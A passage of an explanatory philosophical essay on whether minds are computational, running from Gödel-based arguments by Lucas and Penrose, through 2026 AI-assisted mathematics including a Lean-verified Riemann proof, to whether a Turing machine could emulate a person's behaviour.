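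His example was vision. We can describe how to recognise a triangle, then extend the description to triangles with curved sides, incomplete outlines or only some shading to mark them, though it keeps getting longer. But he thought nobody would try to define in this way what makes any two things look alike. The simplest description of that might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. If so, we have to look at the brain, because we can't deduce what it must be like from a description in words.

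### From the clerk to the whole person

In 1980 the philosopher Judson Webb tried to extend Turing's analysis of the clerk to everything people do. He listed four conditions and wrote that showing one of them to be false would be enough to show that a person is not a Turing machine. Webb seems to have believed that all four are true.

| Webb's condition | Why a clerk meets it | Does a whole person meet it? |
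|---|---|---|
| A person has only finitely many internal states. | The clerk could replace his states of mind with written instructions, which are finite. | Unknown. Neuroscientists usually describe neurons with continuous quantities, which have infinitely many possible values. |
| A person can tell apart only finitely many states of the surroundings. | The method uses only finitely many symbols. | Unknown. Webb said that this would follow if physics allowed only finitely many states, but gave no reason to think it does. |
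| The present state and surroundings determine the next state, in a way that a Turing machine can compute. | The instructions determine what comes next. | Nothing counts against it, but it may not explain how memory works. |
| A person has a finite stock of basic actions, and the present state and surroundings determine which one occurs. | The clerk only writes symbols and moves his attention. | Webb found it hard to imagine that the earliest organisms were different. |

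Turing's reason for the first condition was that a clerk would confuse states of mind that were too alike, which applies only to calculating. Someone who is falling asleep or catching a ball isn't following a method, so it doesn't matter whether they could distinguish their present state from a very similar one. Webb also has to assume that people go through only finitely many states in a finite time, because an accelerating Turing machine could meet all four of his conditions and still compute the halting function.

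Physics might support Webb's view more than Piccinini allows. If the work on black holes mentioned earlier is right, a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, but so does a bucket of water. If having finitely many states made a person a Turing machine, it would make the bucket one too, so it would explain nothing about minds.

Webb introduced his argument as an explanation of Turing's, but Turing thought intelligence took more than following rules. In a 1948 report he wrote that "discipline is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence", and that people also have what he called initiative. He wanted to find out what initiative is and copy it in machines. He was hopeful about this, but presented it as a task for research, not a consequence of his 1936 paper.

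### Psychology without a little man

Suppose a psychologist explains how people recognise faces by saying that an inner observer compares what the eyes see with stored pictures. This does not explain face recognition, because we would still have to explain how the observer recognises faces. Philosophers call such an observer a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

Daniel Dennett argued in 1978 that psychologists can avoid homunculi only if the smallest parts in their theories do jobs that require no intelligence. He identified these with jobs that "any fool can do", which is how he understood the effective methods of Church's thesis. If the thesis is true, a Turing machine can do all of these jobs, so a computer could carry out any psychology without homunculi. Dennett admitted that he could prove neither the thesis nor his other assumption, that a complete psychology is possible.

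Piccinini thinks Dennett is right about theories that explain behaviour by procedures. If a psychologist claims that mathematicians find proofs by a procedure no Turing machine can follow, but can't give instructions for the procedure, the theory contains a homunculus. If the psychologist could explain how people follow the procedure without insight, the explanation would refute the Church-Turing thesis.

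But not every explanation is a procedure. Physiologists explain digestion by acid, enzymes and muscles that churn the food, none of which is a homunculus or follows instructions. The psychologist Fred Attneave had already stated the rule against homunculi in 1961 without mentioning procedures or the thesis.

Dennett also assumes too quickly that a fool with pencil and paper could do any job that requires no intelligence. The ripples that produce the uncomputable wave in the previous section need no intelligence to spread, but no clerk could calculate the wave's height. There is no sign that anything like this happens in neurons, but if it did, a theory could describe it without a homunculus, and a computer could not carry out that theory.

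### Arguing from the physical theses

The modest physical thesis is about physical systems that compute. The brain is a physical system, but the thesis doesn't imply that it computes, any more than it implies that the weather or the solar system does. If neuroscientists established in some other way that the brain computes, the thesis would imply that it is not a hypercomputer. Piccinini finds it plausible that the brain is not a hypercomputer, since neural mechanisms are small and there is little reason to think they can use anything as exotic as the rotating black hole in the previous section.

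The bold thesis applies to the brain whether or not the brain computes. The logician Vann McGee relied on something like it in 1991. He wrote that people are finite systems, that natural forces produce their responses, and that "according to Church's thesis, human behavior ought to be simulable by Turing machine". This follows from the bold thesis, not from Church's thesis. In 1996 the philosopher David Chalmers appealed instead to the laws of physics, which he thought were probably computable. Piccinini treats both as arguing for computationalism, although the sentence he quotes from Chalmers concerns only the simulation of behaviour.

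Piccinini also argues that the bold thesis is false because of the difficulties with randomness and real numbers described in earlier sections. But these difficulties count mainly against exact reproduction, and the bold thesis requires only simulation to a stated accuracy.

Piccinini's other objection applies whether or not the bold thesis is true. Computationalists want to explain what is special about minds. If the bold thesis showed that brains are computers, it would show the same about stomachs and storms, so computation would explain thinking no better than it explains digestion.

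A computationalist could reply that everything computes, and that minds differ from stomachs in which functions they compute. This is reasonable, but it explains minds by the particular functions they compute, and the bold thesis doesn't imply which functions those are.

Successful simulations of neurons don't show that the brain is a computer either. The equations for most complicated systems have no exact solution, so scientists use computers to approximate them for planets, rivers and neurons alike. Neuroscientists would have to do this even if brains didn't compute.

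### Computationalism as an empirical hypothesis

In 1949 Turing and several colleagues discussed minds and machines at the University of Manchester. According to rough notes of the meeting, which Copeland later published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the mathematician Max Newman said that logic could not solve the problem and that people would have to work on it experimentally. Similarly, Piccinini holds that computationalism is true if neural mechanisms perform computations and those computations explain mental capacities, and that the only way to find out is to study the mechanisms.

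Few people would now defend McCulloch and Pitts's theory in its original form, but it showed how unintelligent parts could carry out logic and store information. Many researchers still agree with them that brains compute. Piccinini (2009), in *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, says this has been the mainstream view of cognition for decades. *The Resilience of Computationalism* describes it as only "a partial analogy", so the brain need not resemble a desktop computer in every respect. Miłkowski, in *Why Think That the Brain Is Not a Computer?*, argues that many popular objections interpret the claim uncharitably.

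Von Neumann's lecture contains a good example of the relevant evidence. A nerve impulse either occurs or doesn't, much like a binary digit. But a nerve that signals pressure does so by how often it fires, perhaps 125 times a second under high pressure and 71 under lower pressure, and one missing impulse makes hardly any difference. A stimulus too weak to cause an impulse still has a graded effect on the neuron.

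Von Neumann replied that vacuum tubes, the switches in the computers of his day, are also continuous devices. Engineers treat them as on-off switches because that is how they work in normal use. So we need to know which differences in a neuron's activity affect the rest of the nervous system. If other neurons responded only to whether an impulse arrived in a given interval, the brain would use something like digits. If small differences in timing or voltage regularly changed what an animal did, a purely digital description would leave out part of the mechanism. The brain might then be an analogue computer, or not a computer at all.

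Another test is whether the material matters. A device that only kept a record of how much acid a stomach should contain would digest nothing, but a computer built from transistors can give the same results as one built from vacuum tubes. Cochlear implants bypass damaged parts of the ear and stimulate the auditory nerve electrically, and many deaf people can understand speech with them. At that point, the pattern of impulses seems to matter more than what produced it, as computationalists would expect, but this is not evidence that the later stages of hearing are computations.

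Computationalists also have to connect the computations with mental capacities. The nerves and muscles that keep blood pressure steady might compute something, but keeping it steady is not a mental capacity. To explain face recognition, for example, computationalists would need to identify the computation in the brain and show that interfering with one of its steps changes recognition in the way their theory predicts. A program that recognises faces shows that computation is enough for the task, but people might recognise them in some other way.

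Experts disagree about how much of this work neuroscientists have done. Piccinini wrote in 2007 that computation has no explanatory role in much of the most rigorous theoretical neuroscience, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as central to the sciences of the mind. The Encyclopedia also points out that nobody can test a computational theory without knowing what counts as computing in a physical system. On the loosest account, a rock warming in the sun computes, so no discovery about neurons could show that the brain doesn't.

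## Can human thought do anything that no Turing machine can?

If people can think in ways that no Turing machine can, computation can't explain everything about the mind. The best-known argument that they can, defended mainly by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, is based on a theorem of logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Their conclusion wouldn't contradict the original thesis, because someone who recognises a truth by insight isn't following an effective method. But it would mean that no computer could match everything mathematicians can do and, if thinking is a physical process in the brain, that the bold physical thesis is false.

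### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated so exactly that a clerk could check any proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms for counting, adding and multiplying. A Turing machine can list a system's theorems by going through all possible proofs in order, as in Kripke's argument. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that in every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, some statement of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted.

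An argument like the one about halting produces such a statement. For a formal system F, we can build a machine D that takes a number *n*, searches the theorems of F for the statement "the *n*th machine never halts on the input *n*", and halts if it finds it. Let *d* be D's own number, and let G be the statement "the *d*th machine never halts on the input *d*". If G were a theorem of F, D would find it and halt on the input *d*, so G would be false. So if all of F's theorems are true, G is not one of them. In that case D searches for ever on the input *d*, and G is true.

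Logicians call G a Gödel sentence of F. Its truth follows even from the weaker assumption that F is consistent. If G were a theorem, D would halt, and the record of its run would give a proof in F that it halts, contradicting G. For all but the weakest systems, we can carry out this reasoning inside F, so "if F is consistent, then G" is a theorem of F. If F's consistency were also a theorem, G would be one too, which is impossible if F is consistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no such system, if consistent, can prove its own consistency.

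A stronger system can prove the consistency of a weaker one. Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that the consistency of Peano arithmetic is a theorem of second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers. The consistency of second-order arithmetic is in turn a theorem of third-order arithmetic, and so on. Mathematicians seem able to continue this sequence as far as they like, which may appear to show that no single system contains everything they can prove.

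### Lucas's argument and its gap

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, drew that conclusion and wrote that "minds are essentially different from machines". His argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the arithmetical statements a person can prove are exactly the ones that some machine M prints.
2. If everything M prints is true, then M's Gödel sentence is true and M never prints it.
3. The person can see that this sentence is true.
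4. So the person can prove something that M never prints, which contradicts step 1.

Since M could be any machine, no machine matches the person. The "person" here has to be an idealisation with unlimited time and paper, because real people prove only finitely many theorems, and any finite list is computable. Penrose gave a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

Step 2 is a theorem, but step 3 is not. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out, against an earlier version of the argument, that a person can prove only that *if* M is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. M can print that statement too. To get further than M, the person would have to know that M is consistent, which could be hard to establish because a machine that matched a mathematician might be as complicated as a brain.

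It can be hard to tell whether even a simple system is consistent. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, added as an axiom. The logician Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain calculation never finds a counterexample. If the hypothesis were false, a clerk could find the counterexample, and the enlarged system would be inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. Nobody knew which when Koellner wrote. We now know the system is consistent, but only because of a proof found in November 2026.

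Lucas could reply that an idealised person would eventually settle whether any given system is consistent. But that person could also tell whether any given Turing machine halts, which no Turing machine can do, so Lucas would be assuming his conclusion.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to know which one. Later logicians proved this position coherent. Koellner states their results in a system with axioms about arithmetic, truth and what an idealised mind can prove. This mind is assumed to know every truth of pure logic, draw every conclusion that follows from what it knows, know only truths, and know what it knows. These assumptions are very generous, since most logical truths have more symbols than the universe has particles.

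| Claim about the idealised mind | Is it consistent with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the mind can prove. | Yes (William Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some Turing machine does this. | Yes (Timothy Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the mind knows does this. | No (Reinhardt) |

In the same way, someone can know that one ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one. Lucas's argument refutes only the claim in the last row. Koellner concludes that no argument from these axioms can show that the mind exceeds every machine, and he doubts that Lucas and Penrose relied on anything beyond them.

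### People who make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, because every statement is a theorem of an inconsistent one. Mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing suggested giving up consistency as the obvious way to reconcile Gödel's theorem with a computable intelligence. A machine that makes guesses, detects contradictions and retracts its mistakes is still a Turing machine.

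Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thinks defenders of artificial intelligence should not rely on this reply. He finds it plausible that people have a sound underlying ability which they sometimes apply badly. If human error were the argument's only flaw, no sound system could match our ability in arithmetic, and our mistakes would somehow be essential to recognising Gödel sentences, which he finds very hard to believe.

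Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, argues that Lucas's argument begs the question and implies that Lucas is inconsistent. If Lucas asserts the Gödel sentence of every machine he is shown, then some machine prints all these assertions and their consequences, because writing down a Gödel sentence from a machine's table is an effective method. That machine's own Gödel sentence is among them, so the machine is inconsistent, and so is Lucas. To avoid this, he would have to answer only when the machine he is shown is consistent. No Turing machine can pick out the consistent ones, so he would already need the ability to do something no Turing machine can, which his argument was supposed to establish.

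### Penrose's second attempt

Penrose returned to the subject in *Shadows of the Mind* in 1994, where he first tried to show that we could recognise the soundness of any system that captured our reasoning. He argued that such a system would have axioms and rules, and that we would hardly rely on any that seemed dubious to us. Chalmers replies that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain. Logicians can convert any machine's output into the theorems of a system with axioms and rules, but the resulting "rules" might be as complicated as the brain itself, so we could be using them without being able to check them.

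Chalmers thinks more highly of another argument that Penrose placed near the end of the same chapter. It doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. Suppose that a mathematician called Ada wonders whether her reasoning is captured by a formal system F:

1. Suppose that Ada knows that what she can prove is exactly what F proves.
2. Ada knows that she is sound, meaning that everything she can prove is true. So she knows that F's theorems are all true.
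3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "F captures Ada's reasoning". That axiom is true, so Ada knows that the theorems of F′ are all true as well.
4. So Ada knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. But F′ contains everything Ada can prove, including what follows from her knowledge about F, and it can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture Ada's reasoning.

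This shows only that Ada can't *know* that F captures her reasoning. That would still matter, because it seems to mean neuroscientists could never discover which system a person is.

Chalmers came to think that the mistake is in step 2. Following a suggestion of Daryl McCullough's, he showed that Ada's certainty of her own consistency leads her into contradiction. Gödel's coding method yields a sentence H that amounts to "Ada does not believe H". Ada can work out that if she believed H, her beliefs would contradict each other. Since she is certain that they don't, she concludes that she does not believe H. That conclusion amounts to H, so she now believes H, and her beliefs are contradictory after all. The derivation needs only a few further assumptions, such as that Ada knows Peano arithmetic, can draw simple conclusions and is aware of her own beliefs. Even a mind made of something that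 no computer could simulate would run into the same contradiction, so Penrose was wrong to attribute it to F.

Others have traced the difficulty to Penrose's use of "true" and "provable". He needs to apply these words to statements that themselves contain them, which leads to paradoxes like "this statement is false" unless their use is restricted. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the premises seem to be inconsistent if Penrose uses the words without restriction, and that some of the usual restrictions make his reasoning invalid. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* proves that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. It also presents a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature the paper calls pathological. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*,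 constructed a natural system for such statements and proved that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. The claim that the mind exceeds every machine can be neither proved nor refuted in that system.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed that the human mind exceeds every machine, but he did not think he had proved it. In a 1951 lecture he argued for the weaker conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are arithmetical problems, about whether equations have whole-number solutions, that no human proof could ever settle. He added that both alternatives might be true.

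Suppose that some machine prints exactly the arithmetical statements that an idealised mind can prove, and that these are all true. The machine's Gödel sentence is then true, but the machine doesn't print it, so the mind can't prove it. The mind can't disprove it either, because it proves only truths. The sentence therefore poses an arithmetical problem that humans can't solve, even in principle. Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Reinhardt later proved it from the axioms described above.

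Gödel thought that both alternatives were "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". If the mind exceeds every machine, he argued, its working can't be reduced to the brain's, because the brain seems to be a finite machine made of neurons. He also argued that if some problems are unsolvable, mathematics can't be merely our own creation, because a creator would know everything about what it had created. The first inference depends on the brain being a finite machine, which Gödel did not prove. The second is doubtful too, since the people who invented chess did not know which player, if either, wins with perfect play.

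Avron (2020) disputes that philosophers agree on the disjunction and lists several who have criticised it. The dispute depends largely on whether there is a definite collection of statements that an idealised human mind "can prove". A clerk is easy to idealise because extra paper and time don't change the instructions. But mathematicians sometimes adopt new axioms, and it is unclear which ones they would adopt if they lived for ever. Koellner defends the disjunction within his axioms but is sceptical of the terms of the debate.

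### Uncomputable physics in the brain

Penrose concluded from his argument that physics contains something uncomputable and that brains use it. He looks for it in quantum mechanics. Measuring a quantum system that is in a combination of states yields only one of them. Physicists call this change collapse and usually take its result to be random. Penrose holds that gravity causes collapse even when nobody is measuring, and that a future theory will show the results to be uncomputable rather than random. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons and other cells. If they are right, the brain is a natural hypercomputer.

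The logical argument was the main reason to expect uncomputable collapse, and Chalmers notes that readers who reject it have little reason to accept the physics. Experimenters have tested other parts of the proposal. In a 2024 experiment at Wellesley College, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but the drug might have worked without any quantum effects. In 2020, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported finding none of the faint radiation predicted by the simplest model of collapse through gravity. Penrose does not accept that collapse must produce such radiation.

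Neither experiment tested whether collapse is uncomputable. Even discovering quantum processes in microtubules would not show that it is, since ordinary quantum processes, like those in a quantum computer, are compatible with the bold thesis. Penrose has not stated an uncomputable law that anyone could test. He still defends the idea in *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 conversation that the Foundational Questions Institute posted in November 2026. A separate difficulty is whether delicate quantum states could last long enough in a warm brain to matter.

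### Mathematics by AI systems in 2026

Lucas and Penrose's view suggests that machines will fail at mathematics that requires real insight. In 2026, AI systems did a great deal of such mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the disproof in May of a Paul Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years, a solution in September to the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow, and hundreds of further results that OpenAI released in October.

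On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and proves the right statement, and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

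These results count strongly against the prediction. The computers are ordinary, so a Turing machine could in principle have done their share of the work. That share varies. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Even so, Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

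Some mathematicians and philosophers deny that this is insight. In Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), Peter Sarnak of Princeton accepts that the Riemann hypothesis has been "verified", but for him a theorem is something that people can understand and explain in a lecture. He also says that the machine goes further than people because it builds on their work. De Toffoli and Duede likewise want proofs to give people understanding. All three may be right about what mathematics is for, but Penrose's argument that the mind is uncomputable rests on what mathematicians can find out. If machines can find out the same things without understanding them, his argument is weaker, whatever understanding turns out to be.

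The proof does not affect Lucas's logical argument that each machine has a Gödel sentence it can't prove. This is as true of Claude as of a pocket calculator programmed to do arithmetic, provided its output is consistent. Lucas did not say that machines would fail to prove any particular famous conjecture. A Turing machine listing all Lean proofs would eventually have reached this one, though not in the lifetime of the universe, whereas Alpöge and Claude found it in months.

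Lean has a Gödel sentence too, and anyone who wants to use Lucas's argument to outdo Lean has to know that its logic is consistent. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof, but it assumes set theory. We should expect some such assumption, because by Gödel's second theorem nobody can prove Lean's consistency within Lean if it is consistent. Mathematicians accept set theory because its axioms seem right and have caused no trouble in a century of use. A computer program that started from the same axioms could also print Lean's Gödel sentence.

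## Does it follow that a machine could behave as a person does?

Even if brains don't compute, a computer might still give the answers and make the choices that a person would. The claim that a machine could behave as a person does is therefore weaker than computationalism, and several philosophers have thought that it follows from Church and Turing's work of 1936.

### The short route from the 1936 thesis

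The Churchlands drew a conclusion about behaviour from their claim that a computer can compute any rule-governed function, which we saw earlier is false. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) wrote that a computer with the right program could display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever", so it could hold a typed conversation that nobody could tell from a person's. They admitted that nobody knows which function produces a person's behaviour, but argued from Church's and Turing's results that a computer could compute this "presumably effective" function, whatever it might be. In their view, the only remaining problem was to identify the function and write the program.

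Like their 1983 argument, this one depends on its premise, which is only implied by the words "presumably effective". Neither Church nor Turing gave any reason in 1936 to think that a clerk could work out by rule what a person will say next.

Searle's claim about simulating the brain, which he also made in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, rests on the same unsupported premise. In 1994 the philosopher Samuel Guttenplan made a similar claim, that as long as mathematics can describe how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, some Turing machine will be able to mimic that relationship. This fails for the same reason as the Churchlands' claim, since mathematics can describe the halting function exactly, but no Turing machine can compute it.

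The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea behind Searle's and Guttenplan's remarks the "Simulation thesis". The thesis is false for some possible systems. For actual systems, including brains, it is an empirical hypothesis, like the bold physical thesis.

### The argument from physics

Turing gave a better argument, which starts from physics, in his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He said that a digital computer is universal because it can replace any rival design of calculating machine if we program it to calculate what the other machine would do and print the same answers. So if real brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing listed the assumptions that a critic could reasonably challenge, which are that the brain is more like a calculator than a bulldozer, that calculation can predict its behaviour, and that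 the computer is fast enough and has enough storage. He guessed that the computer would need to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester.

Deutsch is more confident. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that artificial general intelligence, a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, "must be possible". His reason was that a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, in as much detail as we like, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do, given enough time and memory. Spelled out, the argument is as follows:

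1. A person's brain and body are a finite physical system.
2. A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any stated accuracy.
3. A sufficiently accurate simulation would respond to the world as the person does.
4. So a computer with enough time and memory, suitably connected to the world, could behave as the person does.

Someone of whom this conclusion is true is "Turing-emulable", meaning that some Turing machine, suitably connected to the world, would produce the same behaviour.

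Premise 1 is materialism about human beings, which no version of the Church-Turing thesis supports or undermines. Premise 2 is the bold physical thesis. The modest thesis could replace it only if the brain computes, and the original thesis could not replace it at all. The online post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes a passage from the full essay in which Deutsch says he proved universality in the 1980s. But as we saw earlier, his argument covers some finite systems and uses a quantum computer, and the bold thesis is still an open question.

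Premise 3 is about brains, not computability. It requires that a person's behaviour not depend on endlessly fine detail. There is good reason to believe this. Molecules in a warm brain constantly jostle one another, and coffee or a bad night's sleep changes the brain far more, yet the person still speaks the same language, recognises her children and has the same tastes. Traits that survive such disturbances can't depend on much smaller differences. A simulation whose errors are smaller than these disturbances should therefore have the same traits, unless its errors all push in one direction. But what a person does at a particular moment may well depend on much smaller differences.

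### What would the machine have to replicate?

"Behaving as a person does" can mean several things. Suppose the person is called Maria.

| What the machine replicates | Example | Do chaos and randomness prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| One person's actual future | What Maria will say at noon next Tuesday | Yes, except over short periods |
| One person's dispositions | What Maria would do, and how often, in each situation she might meet | No |
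| Behaviour typical of people | What someone or other might say | No |

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine only has to behave like a typical person, not like anyone in particular.

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its state grow very quickly. In Turing's example, moving an electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Suppose small differences in Maria's brain grow tenfold every second. If we measured its state to one part in a million, our forecast would be worthless after about six seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely would gain us only six more. As we saw earlier, growing errors don't count against the bold thesis, but they do limit how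 far ahead we can forecast, because we can measure only so many digits.

Maria's life depends on such accidents too. If one electron in her brain had been somewhere else this morning, she might have ordered soup for lunch instead of salad, but her tastes would have been the same. A simulation that drifts away from the real Maria in this way no longer predicts what she does, but it can still be an accurate copy of her dispositions. Similarly, meteorologists can't tell us whether it will rain in London on a particular day next spring, but their models produce realistic spring weather.

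If some events in the brain are truly random, even perfect measurement would not be enough to predict exactly what Maria will do. But a machine that makes random choices can still match the probabilities, as it could for the radioactive sample discussed earlier. Suppose that Maria drinks tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the others, with no pattern. The best forecast is "tea" every day, which is right 70% of the time. A machine that chooses tea with probability 0.7 agrees with her on only 58% of mornings (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but it reproduces her habit, which a machine that always chooses tea does not. An exact physical duplicate of Maria would also agree with her only 58% of the time.

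Turing answered the objection that the nervous system varies continuously and a digital computer doesn't. He considered a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer couldn't predict these answers exactly. But if the questioner asked for π, the computer could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The questioner would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

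The computer doesn't need real dice. Turing suggested that it could use the digits of π instead. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, likewise holds that a thinking program with a random generator would still think if we replaced the generator with a pseudo-random one, which follows a fixed rule but produces numbers that look random.

### Interaction

So far we have treated behaviour as a function from inputs to outputs. The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued in the 1990s that this leaves out interaction. A Turing machine gets its whole input at the start, works alone and then gives its result. Someone who is driving or talking to a friend keeps receiving new input, and much of it depends on what she has just done. Wegner concluded that interactive systems can do things that no Turing machine can.

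He was right that a conversation isn't one calculation on a fixed input. But we can still describe Maria's part in it as a function from everything she has seen, heard, said and done so far to her next action, or to the probabilities of her possible next actions. A Turing machine that computes this function can hold the conversation by working out one value at each turn and keeping the history on its tape. It doesn't matter how unpredictable her friend is, because the machine only has to respond to him. The function also covers learning and changes of mind, since its input includes everything that changed her.

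Turing had described a simpler case of open-ended interaction. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A small table gives the next position for each position and lever setting. People can move the lever whenever they want, and the table still describes the machine completely. It doesn't need to include past lever movements, because the next position depends only on the present position and lever setting.

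Interaction would produce uncomputable behaviour if the surroundings supplied uncomputable information, such as answers to the halting problem. But a machine in the same surroundings would receive the same information. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* places the computational mind outside the scope of the Church-Turing thesis without proposing hypercomputation. There can be more to a mind than the function it computes, even if a Turing machine can compute that function.

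Having such a function doesn't mean that Maria follows rules. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation. Rules to stop at a red light and go at a green one, for example, don't tell a driver what to do if both light up at once. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can follow consciously, from laws of behaviour such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People obey such laws whether or not they know them, and we can't conclude that they don't exist just because nobody has found them all.

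### A table of every conversation

Maria's function covers infinitely many possible histories, but she will live through only one, and it will be finite. Her actual responses therefore form a finite list, and any finite list is trivially computable.

A typed conversation of 1,000 characters would take a little over a minute to speak. With an alphabet of 30 characters (the letters, a space and a few punctuation marks), there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible strings of this length. For each possible beginning, we could write down something Maria might say next. A machine that only looked up these replies would talk as she does for 1,000 characters, whether or not it was thinking. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine like this that stores a sensible reply to everything a questioner might type.

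Nobody could build this table. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, storing them all would take about 10¹³⁹⁷ universes. A table for a sighted person would be much larger. According to Churchland and Churchland, the retina sends the brain almost a million signals at once. If each signal is either on or off, they can form about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ patterns at any one moment. But if only finitely many differences in what Maria senses and does matter, the table for her whole life is still finite, so some Turing machine implements it.

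The Churchlands were therefore right that a computer could display any systematic pattern of responses, if the pattern covers only a finite life. This does not depend on Church's and Turing's results, because computability alone does not limit what can happen in a finite life. It would be true even if Maria's brain were a hypercomputer, since she would have time to answer only finitely many questions about the halting problem.

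The bold thesis still matters because it implies that another program exists, one that doesn't have to store the answers. This program would consist of the laws of physics and a description of Maria's brain and body. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ particles. If we can describe them one by one, as in classical physics, then even with 10,000 digits for each particle the description has only 10³⁰ digits. (If we also had to describe every quantum link between particles, it could be longer than the table.) We don't know how long such a program would take to run, or how anyone could find it. In 1951 Turing compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write.

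### Can anyone obtain the model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that nobody will ever find the program. Both are materialists, and they argue that we can't get the equations for a brain, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if we had them. A computer runs an algorithm that implements a mathematical model, and if people can't construct an adequate model, no amount of computing power will help. To apply Deutsch's argument to a real brain, we would need its Hamiltonian, the expression for its energy that quantum mechanics uses to derive how it changes. We would also need the starting state of all 10²⁶ particles, and the same for the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could measure the starting state.

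One could try to learn the function from examples instead. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, if the layer has enough units. Landgrebe and Smith point out three limits of these "universal approximation theorems". The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite number of examples will find them. They apply only within a bounded region, so a network that is accurate for temperatures between 0 and 100 degrees may be badly wrong at 150. They also assume a single fixed function to approximate.

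Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human behaviour provides a fixed function, because they think that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at all possible cases at once. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which a player's money is equally likely to grow by half or shrink by 40% each round. Averaged over all possible players, money grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together leave her with 90% of what she had, so she loses about 5% a round. If she starts with $100, she will typically have about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while the average over all possible players is about $13,000 because a few are extremely lucky.

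Training reduces a program's average error on past examples. That error predicts future performance only if future examples come from the same source in the same proportions. If people keep changing in ways that depend on their particular histories, a program could pass every test and still fail the next day.

Much of this is right, but it does not answer Deutsch, who argued that a suitable program exists. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can construct one, and they say themselves that the two claims are compatible. A program can exist even if nobody can find it by observing its behaviour. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried.

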